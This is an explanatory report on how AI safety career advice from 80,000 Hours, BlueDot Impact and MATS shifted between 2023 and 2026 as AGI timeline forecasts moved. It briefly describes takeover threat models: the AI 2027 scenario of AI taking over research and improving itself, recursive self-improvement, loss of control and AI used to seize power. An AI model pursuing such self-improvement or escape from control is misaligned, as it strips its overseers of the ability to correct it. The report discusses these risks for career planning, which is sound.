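# How AI safety career advice changed as expectations of AGI shortened, 2023 to 2026

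## AGI forecasts, the advisers, and what newcomers were told in 2023

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, either by pursuing goals their makers didn't intend or through misuse by people. The field is young and was very small until recently. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated that around 300 people worked on its technical side in 2022, with a range of 76 to 536. Universities taught almost nothing on the subject, so people who wanted to enter the field turned to a few nonprofits for advice and training. Most of these had roots in effective altruism (EA), the movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. Since 2023, their staff have increasingly planned for AI that could match people at most intellectual work within a few years, a small part of a typical forty-year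 career.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters use different thresholds for AGI, so two forecast dates may refer to different events. A person's timelines are their probability estimates for when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. People with short timelines think AGI is likely within about five years.

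Timelines matter to a career because years spent preparing are not spent on direct work, which means a job meant to reduce AI risk now. Preparation builds career capital, the stock of skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that makes a person more effective later. Someone who spends five years on a doctorate gives up five years of direct work for more career capital. That is a poor trade if the decisive events happen before the doctorate is finished, and a good one otherwise.

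Three organisations do much of the advising and training. 80,000 Hours publishes research on which careers do the most good and offers free one-to-one advice. BlueDot Impact runs short online courses on AI safety for people with little or no background. The courses grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a programme that 80,000 Hours was already recommending to beginners. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) runs funded fellowships of a few months, in which newcomers do research under an experienced mentor. It began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and was still called SERI MATS in 2023.

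### How the forecasts moved

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the following months people in the field came to expect AGI sooner. In April 2023, Buck Shlegeris (2023) wrote in *A freshman year during the AI midgame* that the period before AI became a mainstream interest had ended within the past year. In June, 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that AI would transform society by the end of the 2030s. Sceptics also shortened their forecasts, but more slowly. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun had long held that an AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all. According to Rob Wiblin in a January 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, by 2025 both thought it was probably about ten years away.

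Optimism surged again after OpenAI introduced the reasoning models o1 and o3 in late 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and these two solved mathematics and coding problems that earlier systems could not. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected something comparable within two or three. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April, presented a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then improve themselves very rapidly.

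Even these forecasters expected AGI a little later than the excitement suggested. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained in a note on their site that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. A long tail of late dates pulls the median past the most likely year. At the start of 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system even later, in July 2031, which is outside the five years that "short" usually implies.

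In the second half of 2025, people began to expect AGI later. Wiblin's explanation starts with the limits of reinforcement learning, which companies had used to train the reasoning models. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever it did on the attempts that succeeded. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Many people had hoped that skills learned there would carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but through 2025 they mostly did not. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from letting models think for longer on each question, and there were not enough chips in the world to keep extending that time at the same rate. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the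 older method of training on text. By January 2026, the Metaculus date had slipped to November 2033.

Measured progress sped up somewhat even as forecasts lengthened. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI completes about half the time. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon was doubling roughly every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. He had seen reasonable arguments for a much sharper rise, perhaps to eight-hour tasks by that summer. Forecasts lengthened because that rise did not happen.

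The next reversal took about two months. In December 2025, programmers who tried Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, began reporting that they could hand it whole projects. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models on the same day, and each company claimed that its model had been instrumental in its own development. The speed of the change surprised professional forecasters. On 14 January, Cotra had predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from roughly five. Seven weeks later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. That estimate was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained too few long tasks to tell the strongest models apart. Even so, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her January forecasts for software engineering much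 too conservative.

In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, two forecasters brought forward their median dates for an "automated coder". An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. They did so partly because new data led them to think the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. Both forecasters' medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks,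 moved about a year and a half earlier.

Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, forecasts a different event: the full automation of AI research and development. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of this happening by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The new figure depends on the definition of full automation. He gave 30% to "parity", meaning that a leading company would do better to fire everyone in AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave about 26% to a stricter definition, under which firing them all would slow the work by only about 5%. His median date for parity was early 2031.

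Greenblatt changed his view after watching AI systems finish software projects that would take people months or years, provided the systems could easily test their own work and keep correcting it. They still made poor choices on tasks that called for judgement about which idea to pursue, and were improving much more slowly at those. How far a reader should agree with him therefore depends on how much of AI research resembles those easily tested projects, and he thought not that much of it did.

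Wiblin estimated in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July the year's events had shortened his timelines by about a year, and he thought this fairly typical of people who follow the subject. He also withdrew part of his January argument, because an analysis by Redwood Research had found that the cost of AI on METR's tasks was holding steady at around 3% of a human's. He quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher working for the US government, who had written in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. Wiblin agreed, but still thought AGI might not come until the mid-2030s. Nobody knew how wide a range of skills an AI would need before it could improve itself unaided, or whether current methods could teach all of them. Nobody outside the AI companies knew how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on messy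 ones. Even if a company automated its whole research staff, a shortage of chips might still hold back progress.

METR published the most direct evidence on that last doubt on 5 November 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing and staffing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace rising further over the next year.

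The doubling is a central estimate with wide uncertainty. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the full case. METR had data on unreleased models, which earlier commentators lacked. In July, Wiblin had seen performance jump with Claude Mythos, an unusually large model, and then improve at an ordinary pace for two months, and he was inclined to think that size alone explained the jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this explanation was tenable given the public models but no longer fits when the internal ones are included. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work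 of AI researchers and so speed up the building of their successors.

The finding greatly changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and had raised this to about 75% in July. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's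 best human researchers with no AI. In August Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Earlier view | Later view |
|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | Metaculus users, in 80,000 Hours | July 2031 (start of 2025) | November 2033 (January 2026) |
| Automated coder, median | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 (April 2026) |
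| Automated coder, median | Lifland, AI Futures Project | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 (April 2026) |
| Full automation of AI research by end of 2028 | Greenblatt, Redwood Research | About 15% | Just under 30% (spring 2026) |
| Full automation of AI research | Wiblin | Plausible by 2029 or 2030 (January 2026) | Plausible in 2028 (July 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | Even odds before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |

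Most of these rows concern the automation of coding or of AI research, which forecasters expect to come before AGI, though the length of the gap is disputed. Estimates have clearly shortened since early 2026, but they have also been unstable. Within about twelve months, the people who follow the question most closely lengthened their estimates by a year or more and then shortened them again. A doctorate takes four to six years, so a student who changed career plans with each shift in the forecasts would not finish one.

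### What newcomers heard in 2023

Most career advice available to newcomers in 2023 gave little weight to when AGI would arrive. Richard Ngo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, posted "AGI safety career advice" on the EA Forum on 2 May to summarize what he usually told the many people who asked him. He assumed that AGI safety was where readers could have the most impact. Within the field, he put personal fit first, meaning the combination of what a person is really good at and what they really enjoy. He thought the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one far outweighed the other differences in impact between most pairs of AGI safety jobs.

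He had a wide range of jobs in mind, from research and engineering to operations, politics, communications and field-building (bringing new people into the field). He thought readers would learn more about their fit by taking on concrete projects and seeing how quickly they made progress than by reading more. He also urged them to create their own openings. A friend of his had held four jobs at four leading alignment organisations, and none of those jobs existed until she suggested it.

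Ngo thought that alignment research, the technical work of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, mainly lacked good mentors. He advised beginners to prioritise finding the best mentor they could above all, even one outside the field. He thought people trained in physics or mathematics tended to overestimate how much theory they needed, and that first-year undergraduate mathematics and decent coding were enough to start. For governance, he advised picking one narrow topic and trying to become the expert on it. He listed about two dozen topics, including how to track advanced chips and how to detect data centres, and thought someone with no background could plausibly write something that advanced knowledge within six months.

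There was some urgency in this advice. Ngo warned that doctorates are long enough, and timelines short enough, that students should choose a supervisor who would welcome work relevant to alignment. He recommended short master's degrees and policy fellowships as quick routes towards mid-career government jobs. Timelines affected how he advised people to enter a career, but he still based the choice of career on fit.

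Benjamin Hilton's review of technical research careers, which 80,000 Hours published on 19 June 2023, described the entry requirements in more detail. Applicants would generally need a quantitative background, though not necessarily in computer science. A strong software engineer could apply for some research jobs immediately, while other people might need several years to build their skills. Exceptionally talented people had moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Hilton also reported rough tests from two employers. Google DeepMind's safety team would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a new feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Jobs were still hard to get because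 the field was short of managers.

Whether to do a PhD depended mainly on the job a person wanted. Hilton called it practically the default for a research lead, who proposes projects and sets a team's direction, because a doctorate gives practice in both. Many contributors, who carry out the research, did not need one and might learn more from a job in machine-learning engineering. He also warned that doctoral work can be isolating and that much depends on the supervisor.

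He then turned to timelines, and wrote in the heading that the decision does not depend much on them. He conceded that the chance of transformative AI by the end of the 2030s was, other things equal, a reason to seek impact right away, but he thought several considerations outweighed it. Differences in fit between paths probably matter more than a few years' delay, and great uncertainty about the date reduces the expected loss from waiting. Doctoral students can do useful research, and people who start elsewhere also spend their first years learning the basics. A student could also drop out fairly easily if new evidence pointed to shorter timelines.

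How well this advice holds up depends on when one expects AGI. If it arrives at the end of the 2030s, someone who began a doctorate in 2023 would have a decade or more to use it. But that doctorate would end between 2027 and 2029, and Kokotajlo now thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, when only the fastest of those students will have finished. Hilton's remark about dropping out holds for any date. The case for tolerating delay weakens as the expected date gets closer, and it was never meant for timelines of one to four years. 80,000 Hours focused more on AGI in 2025, but its *AI safety technical research* still included the passage in August 2026, with the estimate about the end of the 2030s unchanged.

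A few people were already planning on much less time. In 2023, Ryan Kidd of MATS published a method for choosing which arrival date to plan around. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a schedule for his own life, prompted partly by his 29th birthday and partly by the pace of AI progress. He divided the future into a "midgame", in which AI is a mainstream interest but AGI is not imminent, and an "endgame", in which companies know that they are building systems that could transform the world or take it over. He decided to act as if the midgame would last four more years, which was less than his median estimate, and the endgame three, which was about what he expected. He was therefore deliberately planning for an earlier date than the one he thought most probable.

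The division mattered because he expected different work to be useful in each period. During the midgame he could look for new alignment techniques at an independent organisation and hope that AI companies would adopt them. In the endgame there might be no time to develop anything fundamentally new, and he would probably want to work at or closely with an AI company. One way to prepare was to become so expert in one problem that the head of a company's alignment team would be delighted to hire him when it became pressing.

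Shlegeris set his pace by comparing the four years, which end in April 2027, to an American undergraduate degree. Each month was about 2% of the degree, enough to be worth using well, but a first-year student still has time to explore and should not be sprinting. He had spent much of the previous year feeling rushed and exhausted and guessed that this had made him less productive. So he gave about 70% of his effort to succeeding at his current work. Even assuming four years, he thought it worth spending about 20% on career capital, by learning things with no immediate payoff, such as how generative models work. He kept a little for endgame plans, including conversations with people at the AI companies.

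## How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours made AI its top priority long before its staff expected AGI soon. The original case rested on how bad a catastrophe could be and how few people were trying to prevent one. In an early profile of the problem, Wiblin put the risk of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence at 1% to 10% over the next hundred years. Because the risk was spread over a century, it gave people a reason to enter the field but not to hurry. The field had about $10 million a year in funding, and Wiblin thought that doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1%.

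80,000 Hours was already steering people towards AI safety work in 2015. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that its staff had considered technical safety researchers one of the most pressing gaps in their community that year. They wrote a review of that career, identified 46 people who had studied a relevant technical subject and planned to enter the field because of 80,000 Hours, and found a machine-learning researcher to mentor them. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk first since 2016, but the effort it put into the subject varied over time and between programmes.

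One early effect of shorter timelines was that 80,000 Hours resumed headhunting in 2023, drawing up lists of promising candidates for employers with jobs to fill. It had started this service in 2018 but paused it in January 2021, because advising seemed to achieve more for the money and the small team was running too many programmes. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that it resumed headhunting because its staff knew many more candidates and there were more relevant jobs. Staff also thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which favoured programmes that produce results quickly. A headhunter can fill a post within months, while a student inspired by an article may take years to become a researcher. The growth in contacts and vacancies would have strengthened the case for headhunting whatever the date of AGI, so timelines explain only part of this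 change.

### The announcement of March 2025

On 20 March 2025 Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, announced on the EA Forum that the whole organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to a world with AGI go well. 80,000 Hours gave three reasons. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It believed people had a limited time to influence AGI before governments and others set the laws and norms around it. It also thought it was well placed to help more people do so in that time.

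80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd summarised the case for AGI by 2030 in the primer *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*. He saw a good chance that by 2028 AI agents would surpass people at coding and reasoning and complete computer projects lasting several weeks, which would meet many people's definition of AGI. The computing power used to train AI was growing about fourfold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Todd expected these trends to last four more years unless a war or regulation interrupted them. Between about 2028 and 2032, however, further growth would need more money and researchers than the world could easily supply. He concluded that either AGI would arrive within about five years or progress would slow considerably.

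The other two reasons depend less on the date. Governments may settle the rules for AI well before anyone builds AGI, and a person who expects AGI in 2035 could still think that the late 2020s are the best time to influence it. 80,000 Hours later moved its forecast back by some years but kept its strategy, which fits this reading. The Forum post still has "by 2030", as did the website version until January 2026, but the website now has "within the next decade". According to a footnote in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, staff still consider AGI by 2030 plausible but now think it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. They give neither period a probability above one half.

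In its strategy of May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) used a more cautious date again. It expected AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks, such as scientific research and running businesses, "likely by 2040" and potentially much sooner. In a footnote, it cautions that this is not necessarily its current forecast, because the staff chose a conservative date so that the document would stay current. They were evidently willing to defend the focus on AI using a date ten years later than the one they gave when they announced it.

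### What changed in each programme

How much each programme changed depended on how much time its non-AI work took from AI work. A writer who spends a month on an article about global health cannot spend that month on AI, whereas adding a global health vacancy to the job board takes little time from the search for AI vacancies. 80,000 Hours therefore cut back most on articles. It told readers to expect no new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Existing articles would stay online, but 80,000 Hours would promote them less. Staff would choose topics by how much the work would help AI go better, rather than how closely it related to AI. Engineered pandemics qualified because AI could make them more likely.

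By mid-2025 the web team had added an AI section to the site and published profiles of several dangers besides loss of control. These included the use of AI to seize power and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as they hand over more decisions to AI. The podcast had more to change because it had covered many subjects. Its team considered going from fewer than one interview a week to three episodes a week, with more on AI. It also began hiring hosts, and had four by August 2026.

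80,000 Hours kept jobs in other fields on its job board but raised its standard for them. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, staff began to rely more on outside evaluators and accepted that they might miss jobs at less established organisations. They also tagged the AI jobs they thought most important and tried new ways of ranking the list. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025, the old ranking method worked best in tests.

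Advisers had already given priority to people interested in AI risk, so the announcement changed their work less. They offered calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, instead of waiting for them to apply, but this too had begun before the announcement. At the end of 2023, 80,000 Hours reported that its advising team had spent the year building up headhunting and outreach, and had focused less on increasing the number of calls.

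Headhunting expanded fastest. A search used to take a staff member two to five hours. In April 2025 the team launched a system in which a language model draws up a list of candidates and a person checks it, which can take as little as five minutes. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, up from a previous record of 47. Later that year it moved some effort back to searches led by a person with help from AI, because a few excellent lists for the most important employers seemed more valuable than many good ones.

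The review gives yearly figures for each programme.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast listening hours | 275,194 | 306,205 | 374,880 |
| Hours spent on website content | 119,649 | 153,164 | 157,239 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 4,317 | 5,210 | 5,498 |
| Applications for advice | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Headhunting searches | None reported | 98 | 129 |

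All of these figures predate the announcement, so they cannot show what the shift achieved. They do show that the advice service was under strain, as applications rose by about two-thirds in two years while the number of calls fell slightly.

There is less evidence on results. Between 2023 and mid-2025 the headhunters ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which their work had made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches. The pace has since increased. De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* reports that by August 2026 the service had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025, and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. Roughly half of the people employers hired for these roles had never been in the service's database of more than 16,000 candidates.

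The job board reaches more people. The review counted 142 people who found opportunities through it in 2024, including jobs, grants and volunteer projects. 80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 further placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board had supplied about a fifth of the top candidates, though it was also sending more weak candidates than in 2024. 80,000 Hours thinks its placement counts are too low because it learns of some placements late or not at all. It also says it wrote the 2025 review more positively than it otherwise would have, because challenges are harder to describe briefly.

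80,000 Hours still advised people on careers, drew on the values of effective altruism, and thought that some people should work on problems other than AI. It still calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would change its focus if it came to think another problem was more pressing. Some readers objected that the new focus was too narrow, and the staff described the decision as a bet that might fail.

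### Changes that had other causes

Several changes from the same period had little to do with when AGI might arrive. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours left to help its parent charity, Effective Ventures, deal with the consequences by running it. Interim leaders ran 80,000 Hours until Bowerman took over in January 2024, and the review describes how hard it was to make ambitious long-term plans in the meantime. The announcement may therefore have come when it did as much because the leadership was settled as because many people were forecasting short timelines. 80,000 Hours separated from Effective Ventures in April 2025 to become more independent legally, financially and in reputation.

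80,000 Hours cut its marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million because an internal analysis in 2025 suggested that its advertisements did not attract especially promising people cheaply enough. It had spent $4.8 million over two and a half years, mainly on social media advertising and sponsorship of YouTube channels. Partly because of staff shortages, its advisers also became more selective, which reduced the number of calls by about 20%.

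80,000 Hours decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, before its focus on AGI, after earlier videos had done well and audiences had begun to prefer video to text. The first long film, released in July 2025, reflected the new focus by covering the *AI 2027* scenario. It had 5.1 million views by the time of the review.

### The entry advice in Todd's primer

Todd's primer went further than the announcement by telling individual readers how quickly to move, depending on their experience. He advised people with some work experience, typically aged 25 or over, to spend 20 to 200 hours (half a week to five weeks of full-time work) reading about AI and meeting people in the field, perhaps with a few short projects, and then apply for jobs. They should weigh a job by its fit with their abilities, the quality of the team, how far they shared the organisation's aims, and how much influence the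 role and the organisation had. Those who found a good post should try to excel in it and reassess after a year or two.

Todd expected that many people would not get a job right away. He told them to ask people in the field how to become better candidates over the next 3 to 12 months, and then do only that. He suggested that people who could not find a way in donate money, spread clear thinking about AI, or prepare to switch when new openings appeared.

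He gave beginners similar advice. He thought a round of applications for entry-level jobs and fellowships was often worth trying, especially for people with technical skills, because people learn quickly on the job, but he expected most beginners to need at least one to three years to build a skill first. The skills he listed included policy and political work, machine-learning engineering, information security, communications, forecasting, knowledge of AI hardware, and running organisations. He chose skills that would also make people employable elsewhere, even after further automation. All else equal, he thought people under 24 should focus on building career capital and people over 30 on using the skills they already had.

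Hilton's 2023 review had also allowed for both applying immediately and preparing for years. Todd changed the order, advising readers to apply first and prepare only if employers turned them down, and then for the shortest time that would fix the problem. He didn't tell everyone to drop their studies, and he thought a year of preparation could still be well worth it.

Short timelines were only one of Todd's reasons for favouring early applications. He also observed that few people yet had much expertise in advanced AI, so a newcomer could catch up with a little retraining, and that hundreds of jobs were open. Both reasons would apply even if AGI were decades away. They could also weaken if the field filled up with experienced people, even if the forecasts stayed the same.

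### Matt Beard's three-month guide

By 2026 the organisation was recommending a more definite schedule. In the notes to an interview with Todd that May, Zershaaneh Qureshi pointed readers to "How to get into AI safety in 3 months" by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours. Beard had spoken with hundreds of people who wanted to work on AI risk but did not know where to start. He thought people from many backgrounds could make the switch within three months if they were efficient and driven.

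Beard suggests that everyone start with a couple of dozen hours of reading, at half an hour a day, using a reading list from 80,000 Hours or the material of a BlueDot course. A candidate should then be able to talk with a specialist for thirty minutes and come across as understanding the main problems and a few possible solutions. They should also have a view, however tentative, on how fast AI will progress, which problems matter most, and which organisations have a convincing account of how their work will lead to a good outcome. Most jobs do not require building an AI model, but Beard puts the reading early because employers sometimes reject experienced professionals who do not seem to understand the field or the employer's approach to it.

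Next, Beard advises people to find out which of their skills are in demand. He recommends reading job advertisements well before they are ready to apply, then trying short tests that take a weekend or a few evenings, such as writing about a think tank's report or building a small data tool. A test is useful even if it shows someone that they hate the work. He advises most people to widen their list of options first, then use the tests to narrow it.

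Beard says the next step is to apply for jobs as well as fellowships. He suggests giving perhaps a quarter of the effort to ambitious "dream" jobs and half to the roles that fit best. Depending on the person's situation, the rest could go to safer posts outside AI safety where they would spend a year building a particular skill. Applicants learn from interviews and trial tasks even if they are rejected. There are fewer fellowships for generalists, so he tells them to seek work in operations or start projects of their own.

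Beard wants people to talk to those already in the field as well as apply. He thinks half an hour with a specialist can teach more than a month of private study. He also recommends visiting a centre such as San Francisco, London or Washington, or moving there if possible. A recommendation from someone an employer trusts saves the employer time, but it is not essential, because many organisations hire strangers after paid trial tasks, which some grade anonymously.

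80,000 Hours advises people who are still not getting offers to practise deliberately, by setting specific goals, working at the limit of their ability and getting feedback. It also advises them to publish their work. When it surveyed almost 40 AI safety organisations, employers consistently asked to see applicants' work, since they may have only a few minutes for each application. Beard describes a recent colleague who had built a careers platform for the field. 80,000 Hours noticed him because of the platform and hired him after several rounds of assessment.

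The three months are better understood as a target than as a typical result. At half an hour a day, the reading alone would take about seven weeks, so anyone who wants to finish in three months has to do several steps at once or work much faster. Beard warns that side projects can't always replace experience, and that some people will first need a year working in software, communications or a legislator's office. His evidence is that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. He does not report how many people followed them and didn't find such work, which a reader would need to judge the odds.

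For research, the guide's estimate is also shorter than Hilton's, which is still on the 80,000 Hours website. The two can both be right, because operations and communications jobs require less specialised knowledge than research does. But someone who reads only the guide will expect a much faster career change than someone who reads only Hilton's estimate.

### The 2026 book and a wider range of jobs

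Penguin published Todd's *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* on 28 May 2026. It revises a guide he first wrote ten years earlier, with new chapters on the dangers of AI and the skills that AI is likely to make more valuable. 80,000 Hours had agreed in 2024 to publish with Penguin Random House, before it changed strategy, and went ahead partly because the text was nearly ready and would reach more people. The book is still a general career guide that covers global health and factory farming, but an online chapter, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the risks of advanced AI among the highest priorities. In it, the organisation estimates that around 1,000 people now work on AI alignment and control, roughly three times its 2022 figure for technical researchers.

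Todd described the jobs more fully in his interview with Qureshi, recorded on 7 May. He thought people too often equated AI risk with the technical problem of alignment. He still considered loss of control probably the most important and neglected danger, but he compared the coming change to the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which would create work for many professions. Preventing a small group from using AI to take power requires people who understand politics and society. Protecting against engineered pandemics mainly requires engineers and people who can build companies. Lawyers and philosophers would have to consider whether AI systems can be sentient and how the law should respond.

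Todd also cited surveys by 80,000 Hours in which many organisations named operations as their greatest shortage, meaning management, accounting, hiring, finding offices and the other work of running an organisation. There were also large gaps in government and policy, and in communications, both in press offices and among independent writers. Todd thought people could get into these roles within a couple of months, even with no background in AI.

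The prominence Todd gave this list was newer than the list itself. Ngo had recommended operations, politics and communications in 2023, and the 2025 primer had said that most open positions were not technical. The emphasis changed mostly because of the needs of a growing field and a broader view of the dangers, though short timelines added urgency. Todd reported that in February some forecasters with good records had put the chance of automated AI research beginning in 2026 at about 10%, which shocked him. Even so, he set out three scenarios for AI progress, one of them lasting decades, and did not ask every reader to plan for the shortest.

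### The website in late 2026

The website's layout now reflects the strategy. In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI-focused careers first, from technical research and policy to advocacy and grantmaking, followed by "other top paths", including pandemic prevention, nuclear security and journalism. The list of core problems still included global health, factory farming and climate change. The homepage offered free advice to people interested in helping advanced AI go well, with no technical background required.

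More recent material is aimed at people who already have some influence. Visitors to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a companion to one of its films, answer questions about whether they work at a leading AI company, hold a public or political role, or have professional skills that could affect how people build and use AI. Each answer leads to an argument for acting now, for example that employees of AI companies may soon lose their unusual influence, or that public opinion on AI has not yet split along party lines. None of the questions is about what to study, and a student with no connections would find little there. The questionnaire applies the idea behind the headhunting programme, finding people who can be useful soon, to a general audience.

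The organisation has also begun to advise people who will not change jobs. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), published on 25 November, lists seven projects for them, starting with speaking candidly to friends and colleagues, posting their views on social media and contacting their elected representatives. Wiblin argued that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not treat it as a top issue. If they did, he thought, governments could slow the race between companies. People can start any of these projects within a week and without career capital, so this is the quickest way to start helping that 80,000 Hours has recommended so far.

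## How BlueDot Impact and MATS changed their training

BlueDot Impact and MATS worked on AI from the start, whereas 80,000 Hours had to turn towards it. MATS has always trained people for AI safety research, and BlueDot began with a course on alignment before adding AI governance and biosecurity. BlueDot changed how long its training took, whom it trained and what it did for people afterwards, and its staff gave faster AI progress as one reason. MATS didn't announce a shift like that of 80,000 Hours, but it grew from a pilot with five participants into a programme that has supported more than 500 people, and it made its fellowship longer.

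### BlueDot's courses in 2023 and 2024

BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups that began at the University of Cambridge in 2021. When it became an organisation in 2022, it said it wanted more people to do informed work on some of the world's most pressing problems. Looking back on 2023, it said instead that it wanted decision-makers to be able to ensure that powerful new technologies benefit everyone. It ran courses on alignment, AI governance and pandemics, which took about five hours a week for two to three months.

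BlueDot chose the part-time format because staff expected the most ambitious and skilled people to already have demanding jobs. Staff encouraged students to think at the end of the course about what they could do for the field, and referred promising graduates to recruiters at partner organisations. So BlueDot was already doing some placement work in 2023, though courses were its priority.

In mid-2024 BlueDot Impact asked donors for $5 million. Its *Case for support 2024 2026* set out plans to train about 3,000 people in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025, up from 800 in 2023, while cutting the cost per student from £1,200 to £550. A course now consisted of eight weeks of study and a four-week project. Staff gave no date for AGI, but argued that AI companies were racing, that governments were unprepared, and that steering the technology would take thousands of skilled people.

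In that appeal, BlueDot said it intended to design five to ten new courses in 2025. It also planned to try replacing the four-week project with an intensive weekend, to see whether students would engage more and go on to have more impact. BlueDot made these plans before the reasoning models appeared, and its reasons had to do with growth and teaching.

In late 2024, BlueDot Impact launched a much shorter course, the *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, with three hours of study a day and 20 places in each cohort. BlueDot advertised it by saying that AI was evolving fast and that the need for capable people was growing just as quickly. Faster progress was clearly part of the appeal to students, but it may not have been the main reason for the format, since a five-day course also attracts people who can't commit to three months of evenings.

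### The 2025 plan

BlueDot Impact linked a change in its training to AI progress most explicitly in its plan for 2025. It wrote that o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, had surprised even experts, and that staff then closely reviewed their courses and found them too narrow for what was coming. Staff interviewed more than 50 specialists about how soon dangerous AI would arrive, how much it would cost to keep under control, how quickly bad actors would get it, whether it would favour attack or defence, and how much evidence governments would need before acting.

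The specialists most worried about bad actors tended to want governments to control the training and use of AI centrally, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred many independent developers and a society better able to absorb harm. BlueDot adopted "defence in depth" rather than choosing between these strategies. In this approach, which comes from nuclear power and aviation, engineers stack independent safeguards so that no single failure causes a disaster.

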